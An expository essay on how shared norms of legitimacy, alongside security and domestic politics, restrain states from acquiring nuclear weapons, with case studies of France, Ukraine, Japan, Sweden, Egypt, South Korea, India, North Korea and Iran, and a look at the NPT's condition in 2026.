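# How shared norms of legitimacy restrain states from pursuing dangerous weapons

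## How a norm can stop a state from seeking a weapon

In international politics, a norm is a shared expectation about what states in a given position may properly do. For example, most governments today hold that no state should use poison gas and that a state without a nuclear bomb should not build one. These expectations depend on legitimacy. A rule or act is legitimate when the people concerned believe it is right, whether or not it benefits them or anyone enforces it. Political scientists disagree about how much of states' restraint over dangerous weapons comes from such beliefs and how much from fear, cost and alliances. Nuclear weapons are a good first case because the restraint there is large and hard to explain.

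Far more states could have built nuclear weapons than have done so. Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build the bomb in a crash programme. Ten years later Jacques Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that only about one-fifth of the states able to build it had gone ahead. New nuclear powers kept appearing at about the same slow rate as in the 1950s, although experts had predicted many more ever since France's first test in 1960. Export controls and inspections do not explain this well because, as Hymans points out, the technical capacity had spread long before 1997, when a new protocol first gave international inspections some credibility. Most of the states that abstained had the means, so the explanation must lie largely in what their leaders wanted.

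### Three explanations

Sagan sorts the possible motives into three models. Most American officials and scholars took the first, the security model, for granted when he wrote. In this model, no world government protects states, so a state whose rival acquires nuclear weapons needs a nuclear deterrent too. Strong states build their own, while weak states rely on an ally's promise to retaliate for them, which strategists call extended deterrence, and worry whether the ally would really risk its own cities. On this view, the American weapon prompted the Soviet one, China's test of 1964 prompted India's of 1974, and India's prompted Pakistan's programme. States hold back when no such threat exists or when it passes. South Africa built six bombs in secret and destroyed them in 1991, after a cease-fire in Angola and the end of the Cold War.

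If states seek nuclear weapons for security, the United States should keep its nuclear guarantees to key allies, including the threat to use nuclear weapons first, since an ally that stops trusting the guarantee will build its own weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, is useful mainly because it reassures neighbours about one another. Article VI of the treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, hardly matters, because whether they keep that promise does not affect other states' security. Policy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but cannot end it, since each new arsenal gives another state a reason to build one.

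The domestic politics model focuses on nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who need a popular success, all of whom gain from a weapons programme whether or not the country does. India is Sagan's main case. If China's test had driven the decision, India could have rushed to build a bomb by the mid-to-late 1960s or pressed hard for a security guarantee from a nuclear power. Sagan argues that it did neither consistently, and that officials and scientists quarrelled over the question for a decade. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then approved the 1974 test with a handful of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of it about ten days ahead and the foreign minister 48 hours ahead. Her government's popularity was at a record low before the test, and her support rose by one-third in the month after it. Sagan admits that there is no firm evidence of her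 motives, but the way the decision was made does not suggest a government weighing a military threat.

On this model, a state is more likely to reverse course when its regime changes than when its enemies change. Outsiders should therefore strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb. They can tie loans to cuts in military spending, publish honest estimates of what a programme costs, support civilian control of the army and find other work for weapons scientists. Article VI also matters a good deal on this model, because a pro-bomb politician can win an argument by pointing to nuclear powers that ignore it.

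In the norms model, leaders seek or forgo weapons because of shared beliefs about what is legitimate and appropriate for a state like theirs. Such beliefs change slowly, so a rival's bomb need not set off the chain of new weapons programs that the security model predicts, or at least not soon. Sagan also thought that a norm against all possession of nuclear weapons might gradually emerge. Under this model, nuclear powers should make the bomb less admirable by no longer threatening to use it first and by taking the promise of disarmament seriously.

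### Weapons as symbols

Sagan borrows the core of the norms model from sociologists who noticed how closely modern organisations copy one another, even where copying serves no practical purpose. Air Malawi and Royal Nepal Airlines existed because their governments believed that a modern state has a national airline, not because the airlines were a cheap way to move people. Poor countries with very few scientists set up official science boards for the same reason. States can also keep armies and weapons, like flags and Olympic teams, because they believe a modern state has them.

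Norms can push a state towards a weapon or away from it, depending on what the weapon stands for at the time. In the 1960s, a nuclear test meant entry to the "nuclear club". Sagan argues that by the 1990s the NPT had made treaty membership the source of prestige, and a state that newly acquired a bomb would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq. He supports this by contrasting France, which built the bomb in the earlier period, with Ukraine, which gave up an inherited arsenal in the later one.

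Power as well as belief brought about this shift. Sagan draws here on political scientists, who give power a larger role than sociologists do. Religious and liberal campaigners made the case against slavery, but the Union army at Gettysburg and British warships patrolling between Africa and Brazil turned their conviction into an international rule. The nonproliferation norm, which the NPT sets out and which forbids acquiring nuclear weapons, also needed the support of the strongest states, and they backed it because it served their interests. But once other countries believed in the norm, they could hold those states to it.

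In his example, from January 1995, the Clinton administration dropped a long-standing US demand that any treaty banning nuclear tests let its members leave after ten years. Pentagon officials defended the escape clause as necessary for national security. But senior officials had concluded that the non-nuclear members of the NPT thought it illegitimate in view of Article VI, and that insisting on it might wreck the negotiations to make the NPT permanent. This is good evidence that a norm held by other governments can constrain a powerful state, but weaker evidence that American leaders shared the norm, since they gave way to save a treaty they wanted.

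### Guarantees against norms

Some of the three models' recommendations fit together. The United States could, for instance, support permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stay non-nuclear, which would loosen the tie between the bomb and prestige without weakening anyone's defences. (India tested again in 1998, so for India that chance has gone.)

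The models have conflicting implications for guarantees to allies. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, including by using them first if necessary, removes that ally's reason to build its own. But it also makes nuclear threats look like normal great-power behaviour to every ambitious government. Keeping the guarantee therefore weakens the norm, but if Washington withdraws it to strengthen the norm, a frightened ally may build a bomb. Sagan sees a similar problem in threats of nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attack. A small country whose neighbour has nerve gas is unlikely to think its own bomb improper if the world's strongest conventional military power claims to need nuclear weapons to counter such attacks. He offers no solution, and expects American leaders to face a choice between weaning allies off nuclear guarantees and upholding a norm that leads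 logically to American nuclear disarmament.

The severity of the dilemma depends on how much the norm restrains states. Sagan himself grants that the security model best explains the largest number of decisions to build the bomb, and claims only that different cases have different causes. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states, and weak states without ironclad guarantees of protection, decide that the bomb is essential to their security. If they are right, many of the states that abstained did not need the bomb for their security, and no norm was necessary to restrain them.

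Niv Farago (2025) argues in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that security worries also underlie the domestic and normative factors. He disputes Sagan's account of India, noting that Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri did ask the superpowers for security guarantees after China's nuclear test, while telling his chief nuclear scientist to shorten the time needed to make an explosive.

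His most telling case is Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power in 1979, believed nuclear weapons violated Islam and its idea of a just war. He froze contracts with German and French firms for nuclear reactors, cancelled a fuel agreement and cut the atomic agency's staff, even though tension in the Gulf was already rising. Iraq then fought Iran for eight years and used chemical weapons, the powers supporting Iraq ignored this, and Iran's leaders restarted the programme. Farago takes this as evidence that security outweighed norms. But the case also shows a leader's belief holding back a programme until the pressure became very great, which a model based only on security would not predict. Part of the evidence is ambiguous, because reactors also produce electricity and Khomeini disliked them as a product of the West.

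### What a norm covers, and what it means to accept it

Norms about weapons forbid different things. The nonproliferation norm forbids acquiring nuclear weapons, though the NPT leaves five recognised nuclear powers with their arsenals. The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons. (A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable or disgraceful, rather than as an option to weigh.) The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Restraint in one of these respects is not evidence of restraint in another. A country that has kept its warheads unused for decades has shown restraint in use but not in acquisition. Giving up weapons a state already has is probably the most demanding, because its generals rely on them.

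Governments also differ in their attitudes to a rule. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd 1999) asks why states follow rules when no central power enforces them. A government may comply because it fears punishment, because compliance serves its interests, or because it accepts the rule, meaning that its leaders regard it as right for states like theirs. Acceptance is separate from formal consent, which is the act of signing or ratifying a treaty. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea were all parties to the NPT when Sagan listed them in 1996 as states that appeared to have vigorous weapons programmes. Neither their consent nor whatever their leaders believed about the rule stopped them. In Iran, consent and belief came from different leaders, since the Shah's government joined the treaty and Khomeini objected to nuclear weapons on religious grounds.

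When circumstances change, a government that consented to a rule without accepting it has reason to keep it only if doing so still benefits it or cheating looks dangerous. It may not even have to cheat, because the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges its supreme national interest to be at stake. Leaders who accept a rule have a further reason to keep it after inspections end, though Khomeini's case suggests that this reason has limits too.

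### How a norm spreads

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the standard account of how acceptance of a norm grows, describing a life cycle in three stages. In the first stage, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of governments. Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker behind the Red Cross, did this for the protection of medical staff and the wounded in war. He had to convince commanders who had always treated captured doctors as spoils. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm quickly, often without any pressure at home. In the last, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop discussing it.

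Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reached the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about one-third of all states had adopted it. Their clearest example is votes for women. Twenty states had granted women the vote by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls convention, and all of them did so under strong domestic pressure. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments join a cascade because they want the standing abroad that supports their authority at home, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. The converse of that last motive is stigma, the loss of standing that attaches to a weapon and to those who hold or use it.

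The one-third figure is an observed regularity, and the researchers who found it say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or where to expect it. It also needs care when applied to weapons, because a country that keeps a secret arsenal endangers every country that has disarmed, whereas one that refused women the vote in 1935 wronged its own citizens but did not make reform dangerous for its neighbours. Which states adopt a weapons norm therefore matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call states critical if the purpose of the norm is compromised without their adherence. On landmines, a country that neither made nor used them was not critical, but France and Britain both produced them and may have helped to set off the cascade when they backed the ban in 1997. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did without the United States.

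Other states can be critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa under Nelson Mandela was in the same campaign. Such standing helps a norm spread, but it does not reduce the arsenals of states that do not adopt the norm.

Where a treaty exists, Finnemore and Sikkink also propose using the point when it has enough ratifications to enter into force as a shortcut for measuring when enough states have adopted the norm. But this measures only formal consent. A norm against a weapon could count as adopted by enough states even if those most able to build the weapon had not signed the treaty or had signed without intending to comply.

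### An illustration in numbers

A simple example, invented for this text and not based on real measurements, shows how beliefs and punishment can combine. Suppose a state pursues a weapon if M + P exceeds L + pS. M is the weapon's military value, and P is the prestige it brings, which is negative when the weapon is stigmatized. L is leaders' own reluctance to break a rule they accept, p is the chance of detection, and S is the severity of the punishment that follows.

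| Situation | M + P | L + pS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb brings prestige, leaders accept no rule against it (M = 6, P = 3, L = 0, pS = 2) | 9 | 2 | Builds |
| The bomb carries a stigma, leaders accept the rule, detection is likely (M = 6, P = −1, L = 2, p = 0.9, S = 5) | 5 | 6.5 | Abstains |
| Same punishment, but P and L are zero | 6 | 4.5 | Builds |
| Same stigma and acceptance, but no punishment | 5 | 2 | Builds |
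| As in the second row, but a war raises M to 8 | 7 | 6.5 | Builds |

In the third row, the punishment that was enough earlier no longer restrains the state, because neither stigma nor acceptance supports it. In the fourth row, beliefs fail without punishment. With these numbers, restraint requires both beliefs and punishment, so a historian who looked only at the sanctions or only at the speeches would credit the wrong cause. The last row resembles Iran's situation in the 1980s.

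Real cases are more complicated, partly because the terms depend on one another. Sagan observes that governments can threaten joint sanctions more credibly when they already share a norm, so a norm can raise S as well as L. Including L in the sum does not reduce belief to self-interest, because, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, rational choice theory does not require people to want only material things. They also allow that leaders may instead ask what someone in their position is supposed to do, without adding up gains. A true taboo works this way, so no value of L describes it properly.

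### What would count as evidence

Finnemore and Sikkink insist on identifying a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, it is easy to find a state without a bomb and assume that a norm held it back. Sagan complains of the same mistake in the security school, whose scholars observe a decision and then work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it.

Leaders' private statements are better evidence of their motives than their public explanations, because they have every reason to present a decision publicly as wise or honourable. President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the country had built its bombs against a Soviet threat, which became plainer when Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975. But Sagan shows that the research began in 1971 and that the government approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974,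 before the Cuban troops arrived. Minutes and diaries are better sources because the speaker usually has less of an audience to impress. If they show ministers rejecting a weapon because their country does not build such things, and nobody mentions sanctions, that is good evidence that a norm restrained them.

Where private records are missing, Hymans has tried to infer leaders' beliefs from their speeches by scoring how they describe their own nation relative to others. He expects leaders who combine hostility to an outside rival with high national pride to want to build a weapon. Among Australian prime ministers over thirty years, John Gorton scored high on both and was the only one who tried to get the bomb. But William McMahon had similar scores and worked to stop the project, so the method gives a hint at best. Silence is also hard to interpret, because leaders who have fully internalised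 a norm no longer discuss it. The archive of a government that found a weapon unthinkable may therefore look much like that of a government that never wanted one.

A state's behaviour is stronger evidence of a norm's effect when other explanations are weak. In the terms of the illustration, if a weapon would have been useful and its owner had little retaliation to fear, M was high and pS was close to zero. If the leaders still held back, stigma or acceptance must explain most of their restraint. Such cases are few, and they require a judgement about what commanders at the time believed the weapon could do, since later experts may rate it quite differently.

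Violations can also be evidence of a norm, because people who break a rule they recognise tend to hide it or make excuses. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign of a norm against landmines, since without one there would have been nothing to justify. Such an excuse proves that a government knows what others expect of it, but not that its leaders share the expectation, since fear of sanctions can produce the same excuses as shame. Secrecy can also have causes unrelated to any norm. South Africa's government burned the plans and records of its nuclear programme before it revealed that the programme had existed, and Sagan argues that it did so because it feared the African National Congress would inherit the bomb.

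## France built the bomb and Ukraine gave it up

France decided in the 1950s to build nuclear weapons, and Ukraine decided in the 1990s to hand over the warheads the Soviet Union had left on its territory. These two cases are the basis for Sagan's claim that the NPT changed what the bomb symbolized.

### France, before there was a treaty

The usual explanation of the French bomb is the Soviet threat and doubt about American protection. In this account, the Suez crisis of 1956 convinced French leaders that they needed their own deterrent, after a Soviet nuclear threat and American economic pressure forced France and Britain to withdraw their troops from Egypt. In 1959, a year after returning to power, Charles de Gaulle asked President Eisenhower whether later presidents would risk the ruin of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free.

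The Suez crisis of 1956 cannot explain why France began its weapons programme, because the work was already under way. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research at the atomic energy commission in December 1954, and the defence ministry authorised money for a prototype in May 1955. It is also unclear why a bomb would have saved the Suez expedition, since Britain already had one and withdrew as well.

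The Soviet threat was older than Suez, though, and Sagan addresses it by comparing France with other European countries. West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland could all have built nuclear weapons too, but only France did. The others faced much the same danger and had no better reason to trust the United States. Several had been America's enemies or neutral in the Second World War, while France was an old ally.

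Sagan argues that France's loss of rank set it apart. Others had liberated it, and it was losing its empire. The stated purpose of a 1951 five-year plan was that France should still be an important country in ten years. De Gaulle told Eisenhower that France meant to have atomic weapons because it would be unworthy of itself without world responsibility. He seems to have worried much less about a Soviet attack. France had no usable nuclear force during the Berlin crisis of 1958 or the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet he was confident both times that Moscow would not risk attacking NATO's European members. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" French governments also declared that their weapons should point in every direction, which makes more sense as a claim to independence than as a plan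 against the one country that threatened them.

This is good evidence about de Gaulle, but he took office more than three years after the programme began. Sagan offers little evidence about the governments that started it beyond the plan of 1951. Rank and security are also hard to separate in de Gaulle's words, because a leader who doubts his ally wants independence partly to be safe.

France's neighbours are a problem for the norms model too. If a bomb marked a state as modern in the way a national airline did, Italy and Belgium should have wanted one as well. The belief must have been the narrower one that great powers have the bomb, and it moved France because France still thought of itself as a great power. The nonproliferation norm set out in the NPT cannot explain why the others abstained either, because the treaty opened for signature only in 1968.

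Some of them had simpler reasons not to build a bomb. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the deal that let it rearm and join NATO. Sweden and Switzerland were seriously studying a bomb in the 1950s, so they had not really abstained. The comparison shows that the Soviet threat alone did not make a state build nuclear weapons, but it explains little about what held the others back.

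### What Ukraine inherited

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons. By June 1996, every warhead had gone to Russia.

Sagan thinks neither the security model nor the domestic politics model would have predicted Ukraine's disarmament. Ukraine was quarrelling with Russia over Crimea, and prominent American security scholars argued that it needed a deterrent. Public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to 36 per cent in March 1993 and to as much as 45 per cent that summer. Leonid Kuchma, first prime minister and then president, had run the factory that made the missiles. Yet in November 1994 Ukraine's parliament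 voted by a large majority to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state.

In Sagan's view, the norm influenced Ukraine in four ways. First, before independence, Ukrainian politicians used it to separate themselves from Moscow. In 1990 the republic tried to join the NPT in its own right, and that July its parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that promised not to accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Deputies hardly debated the clause, but anyone who later wanted to keep the arsenal had to argue for breaking a public promise. Even the hawks mostly asked to keep it only temporarily.

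The norm also removed the prestige of having nuclear weapons, and officials in Kyiv argued that renouncing them would do more for Ukraine's standing than joining states like North Korea and Iraq. It made the threat of joint economic pressure more credible and American money for dismantling easier to accept. Because of the treaty, the payments looked like help for a country keeping its commitment rather than a foreign government buying Ukraine's weapons.

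Joint pressure would have worked even if Ukrainian leaders didn't care about the norm, as long as foreign governments did. The other three effects depend on Ukrainian leaders, or at least their voters, caring about promises and reputation. To judge how much they cared, we need to know what Ukraine was actually giving up.

### Weapons that Ukraine could not fire

Only the Russian president had the launch briefcase and its codes. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a hotline to Moscow and a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The code gave him a veto as long as the general refused to carry out a Russian order without it. Kravchuk also wanted a device that would physically block a launch, but the head of the firm that designed the guidance systems said nobody could install one without Russia's agreement.

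Ukraine did hold the warheads themselves. Budjeryn had written in her book on the subject that Moscow still ran the central warhead stores, but Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, remembered Ukrainian officials telling him otherwise. Budjeryn agreed with him, citing the memoir of a Ukrainian missile commander (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*). So Ukraine had more of a choice than earlier accounts suggested.

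Ukraine needed much more than the warheads it held to have a deterrent. Warheads need maintenance and eventually replacement, and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. It had the expertise to build plants for either but not the money, and its efforts ended with a feasibility study for an enrichment plant.

General Volodymyr Tolubko, a deputy and former missile commander, was one of the few people who openly argued for a permanent deterrent. In July 1993 he proposed keeping the 46 most modern missiles to deter the United States, but admitted that this would need close cooperation with Russia. The Foreign Ministry replied that Moscow would agree only if Ukraine entered a close political and military union with Russia. Ukraine would thus have had to give up much of the independence that the weapons were meant to protect in order to have a working deterrent.

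All this weakens Ukraine as a test of the norms model. The military value of the weapons (M in the earlier numerical illustration) was low, and the expected punishment (pS) was high. A state in that position might well disarm even if its leaders had no reluctance of their own.

### Pressure and its limits

The punishment came from the United States and Russia, which agreed that Ukraine should not keep nuclear weapons. In December 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, said that republics seeking full independence should join the NPT without nuclear weapons, and the United States would give diplomatic recognition only to those that pledged to do so. Russia wanted to be the only Soviet successor state with nuclear weapons. According to Budjeryn's *Looking Back*, American officials also let Ukraine know that it would not get aid, compensation or security assurances until it joined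 the NPT. By early 1993 Ukraine was internationally isolated and was the only one of the states concerned that had not ratified START, the treaty cutting the former Soviet arsenal.

Budjeryn accepts that this mattered but denies that it explains everything, because the same two powers pressed three countries and got three different responses. Belarus, which had suffered badly from the Chernobyl accident, had already declared that it wanted to be free of nuclear weapons and needed no coercion. Kazakhstan had made no such declaration, and its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, spoke of a temporary nuclear status and asked for American guarantees. He conceded in May 1992 on a visit to Washington, when he also had an oil deal to sign with Chevron. Ukraine bargained until 1994.

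The difference between the three supports the security model more than Budjeryn's article suggests. Robin Möser, reviewing her book, points to her own remark that each country's willingness to disarm depended a great deal on its relations with Russia. Kazakhstan had just signed a defence treaty with Moscow. Ukraine, which was arguing with Moscow over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, held out longest.

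What Ukraine asked for is a better sign of the norm's influence. From 1992 its officials claimed to "own" the weapons as an equal successor to the Soviet Union, while insisting they did not seek control of them. Kravchuk and the diplomats meant that Ukraine deserved compensation for giving up valuable property. A group in the Rada led by Yuri Kostenko, the environment and nuclear safety minister, wanted to keep some missiles until the country had other means of protecting itself. But they too said Ukraine would eventually disarm, and Budjeryn finds no sign that they thought of the arsenal in military terms.

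Ukraine's claim conflicted with the NPT, which recognises only states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Ukraine could have maintained it only by staying outside the treaty. Its negotiators therefore argued about the timing, compensation and conditions of disarmament, and hardly anyone argued against disarmament itself.

The best private evidence is a memorandum that the Foreign Ministry sent to Ukraine's leaders in February 1993. It recommended giving up the weapons and warned that keeping them would make Ukraine a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime" and set a dangerous example to other countries close to a bomb. The officials had no public to impress, but they argued largely from what other governments would do and think. The memorandum therefore shows that the norm constrained Ukraine through the expected reactions of other governments, but it is weaker evidence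 of whether the officials thought the rule was right.

Kravchuk comes closest to real acceptance. He was a senior official in Ukraine when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and he said in 1993 that all countries should destroy their nuclear weapons. But according to Polina Sinovets, who interviewed him in 2016, he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. She adds that the dismantling plant he wanted the United States to fund could also have been used to rebuild warheads.

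Other politicians were less committed to the rule. The non-nuclear clause in the 1990 declaration came from Rukh, the main pro-independence party, for which "anti-nuclear" had come to mean "anti-Soviet". Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, explained that a nuclear Ukraine would have remained tied to Russian forces and could not have been fully independent. Rukh's leaders had supported renunciation partly because it helped the cause of independence. After Ukraine became independent in 1991, that reason was much weaker, and they became more demanding and began to speak of Ukraine as a rightful heir to Soviet weapons.

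On this evidence, Ukraine's weakness and outside pressure made disarmament likely, while the norm made delay hard and shaped the terms. Sagan says that nobody can be sure what Ukraine would have done without the NPT. His account of how the norm reinforced American and Russian pressure fits the archives well, but they do not show that Ukrainian leaders would have given up a usable arsenal because they thought it wrong to have one.

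### The Budapest Memorandum

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on how Ukraine would be compensated for giving up its nuclear weapons. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for destroying missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine saw the compensation as recognition that it had owned the weapons.

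Ukraine did much less well on security. It had asked for guarantees but got a memorandum, which Russia, the United States and Britain signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and to consult if anyone questioned those commitments. The memorandum did not specify what would happen if a signatory broke its word. Its substance had hardly changed since the American offer of 1992, and Kuchma had no illusions about it. Budjeryn quotes him as saying soon afterwards that if Russia went into Crimea tomorrow, nobody would raise an eyebrow.

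After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called the consultations that the memorandum provided for. They took place in Paris, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend even though he was in the city, as Budjeryn told Connecticut Public (2022). Moscow argued that it had signed with a different Ukrainian government, but such agreements bind a country even after its government falls.

### Japan, Sweden and Egypt

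Ukraine had to decide what to do with weapons it had not built. Countries that could have built their own but did not are closer to the question the norms model was meant to answer. Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) studies several of them, including Japan, Sweden and Egypt, and argues that the NPT and the diplomacy around it changed what their leaders wanted. She borrows three processes from social psychology: leaders may be persuaded that the bomb is a bad idea, they may conform because they want approval or fear disapproval, or they may copy a country they admire. Only persuasion amounts to full acceptance, since a leader who conforms may want the bomb again when seeking approval from a different audience.

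Etel Solingen explains restraint by how leaders stay in power. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007) she argues that governments whose supporters depend on exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme scares off investors and invites sanctions. Governments that rely on protected industries, the army and nationalism have less to lose. Sagan had already drawn on her earlier work on Argentina and Brazil. The two countries dropped their nuclear rivalry in the 1980s although neither had become much safer, and Argentina had even lost a war to a nuclear power, Britain, in 1982. But civilian governments backed by banks and exporters had replaced military ones. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both showed restraint well before they formally agreed to it.

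Sweden fits Rublee's argument better. In the 1950s it had a serious weapons programme with considerable public support, but opinion turned heavily against the bomb in the 1960s. Sweden depended on foreign trade throughout, so Solingen's theory does not easily explain this shift. The shift came before the NPT, but Swedish diplomats were already involved in the disarmament talks that led to it, and a norm can influence people before it becomes a treaty. A defender of the security model would point out that Sweden, though neutral, could reasonably expect American help against a Soviet attack.

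Japan's restraint is harder to attribute to a single cause. It publicly renounced nuclear weapons in 1967 and ratified the NPT in 1976. The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, dependence on exports and the American security guarantee all discouraged it from building them. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato, who announced the renunciation, had privately told the American ambassador in December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, that Japan ought to have nuclear weapons too. His public statement is therefore poor evidence of his beliefs, but it constrained his successors much as Ukraine's 1990 declaration constrained its later leaders.

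Egypt had no comparable guarantee, and it had fought several wars with Israel, which most governments believed had acquired the bomb by the end of the 1960s. Gamal Abdel Nasser's government signed the NPT in 1968, but Egypt ratified it only in 1981, under Anwar Sadat, who had opened the economy, made peace with Israel and wanted American aid and foreign reactors. That sequence fits Solingen's argument, since signing required little of Egypt under Nasser and the binding commitment followed the turn to the West. An outside observer would see much the same sequence if Egypt were conforming in Rublee's sense. The security model can also explain Egypt's restraint. Monteiro and Debs argue that a state weaker than its rival and without a strong protector may have no chance to build a bomb, because the rival can attack before the bomb is ready.

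South Korea in the 1970s counts against both Rublee and Solingen. Its economy was growing on exports and it had signed the NPT in 1968, yet President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops. He ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the programme under heavy American pressure. Farago's claim that security worries lie beneath the other motives fits this case well, but it fits Sweden less well, whose position between the two blocs changed little while its opinion about the bomb was reversing. The three explanations fit different countries best, as Sagan expected. None of the cases shows acceptance alone restraining a state that feared for its security and had a real chance of getting the bomb.

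### Countries that reject the rule

India never signed the NPT and says openly that its rule on who may have nuclear weapons is wrong. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Indian governments have long called this discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for good and requires all others to forgo them. Jaswant Singh called it "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India held its second round of tests and he became foreign minister. India is objecting to the legitimacy of the norm itself, and many members of the treaty share part of that objection, as their complaints about Article VI show.

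Punishing India might still have deterred other states, but the United States lifted most of the sanctions it imposed after the 1998 tests within about three years. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full inspections. Those countries gained a partner, and other governments saw that a large, friendly country could break the rule and be forgiven.

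North Korea joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985, announced in 1993 that it was leaving, suspended that decision, and withdrew in January 2003. Governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, because North Korea used the treaty's exit clause. It tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, imposed sanctions in response. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Enforcement of the nonproliferation norm had always depended on the great powers wanting the same thing, as the United States and Russia did over Ukraine, but they no longer agree about North Korea.

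### The norm in late 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 made Ukraine's disarmament look like a mistake to many people. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) draws the lesson that security comes from power, which for many countries means nuclear weapons. Pifer disagrees that disarming was a mistake. He argues that if Ukraine had kept its warheads in the 1990s, it would have lost its partnership with the United States and NATO, along with the loans and aid that kept it going through a severe economic contraction. Few people in Kyiv expected a major Russian attack, and he concedes that if they had, the outcome might well have been different.

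That defence is convincing about 1994, but it offers little reassurance to a government deciding today. Russia's arsenal has protected it during the war, because Washington, fearing escalation, ruled out sending troops from the start. Even a government that doubts Ukraine could have kept a working deterrent can see that a nuclear power broke promises it had made in return for disarmament, and that the other signatories did not fight to uphold them. Möser concludes that the NPT's normative power has weakened badly since the 1990s.

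The attacks on Iran have had a similar effect. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and American bombers joined in nine days later. This could be called enforcement, since Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need. But Israel is a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and the targets included sites under IAEA inspection. Iran was bombed while it belonged to the treaty, whereas North Korea left and built its weapons without being attacked. North Korea also had artillery that could always reach Seoul and the backing of China, but governments that feel threatened may still compare the two cases.

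These quarrels kept the treaty's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, from reaching agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never asked it to decide on the eight-page draft. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that the conference had never before failed three times in a row.

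A failed conference does not mean that the norm has collapsed. Members again declared their support for the treaty, and most defended language supporting the nuclear test ban when the United States tried to remove it. The text that failed was about Iran's case, and Iran did not claim a right to the bomb. The behaviour of the five recognised nuclear powers is probably more damaging. They disagreed about almost everything else, but according to Flatoff and Kimball they worked together to remove from the draft specific steps towards reducing their arsenals and relying on them less. If the norm's legitimacy depends on Article VI, as Sagan argued and as many non-nuclear members say, the states with the most power to enforce the norm are also weakening it. The next review conference is not due until 2031.

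Allies of the United States have begun to discuss the bomb more openly. A 2022 survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 71 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Two years later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, surveyed South Korean experts and officials and found 34 per cent in favour and 53 per cent against. This gap between the public and the experts and officials resembles the one in Ukraine in 1993, when public support was growing while the Foreign Ministry warned of isolation.

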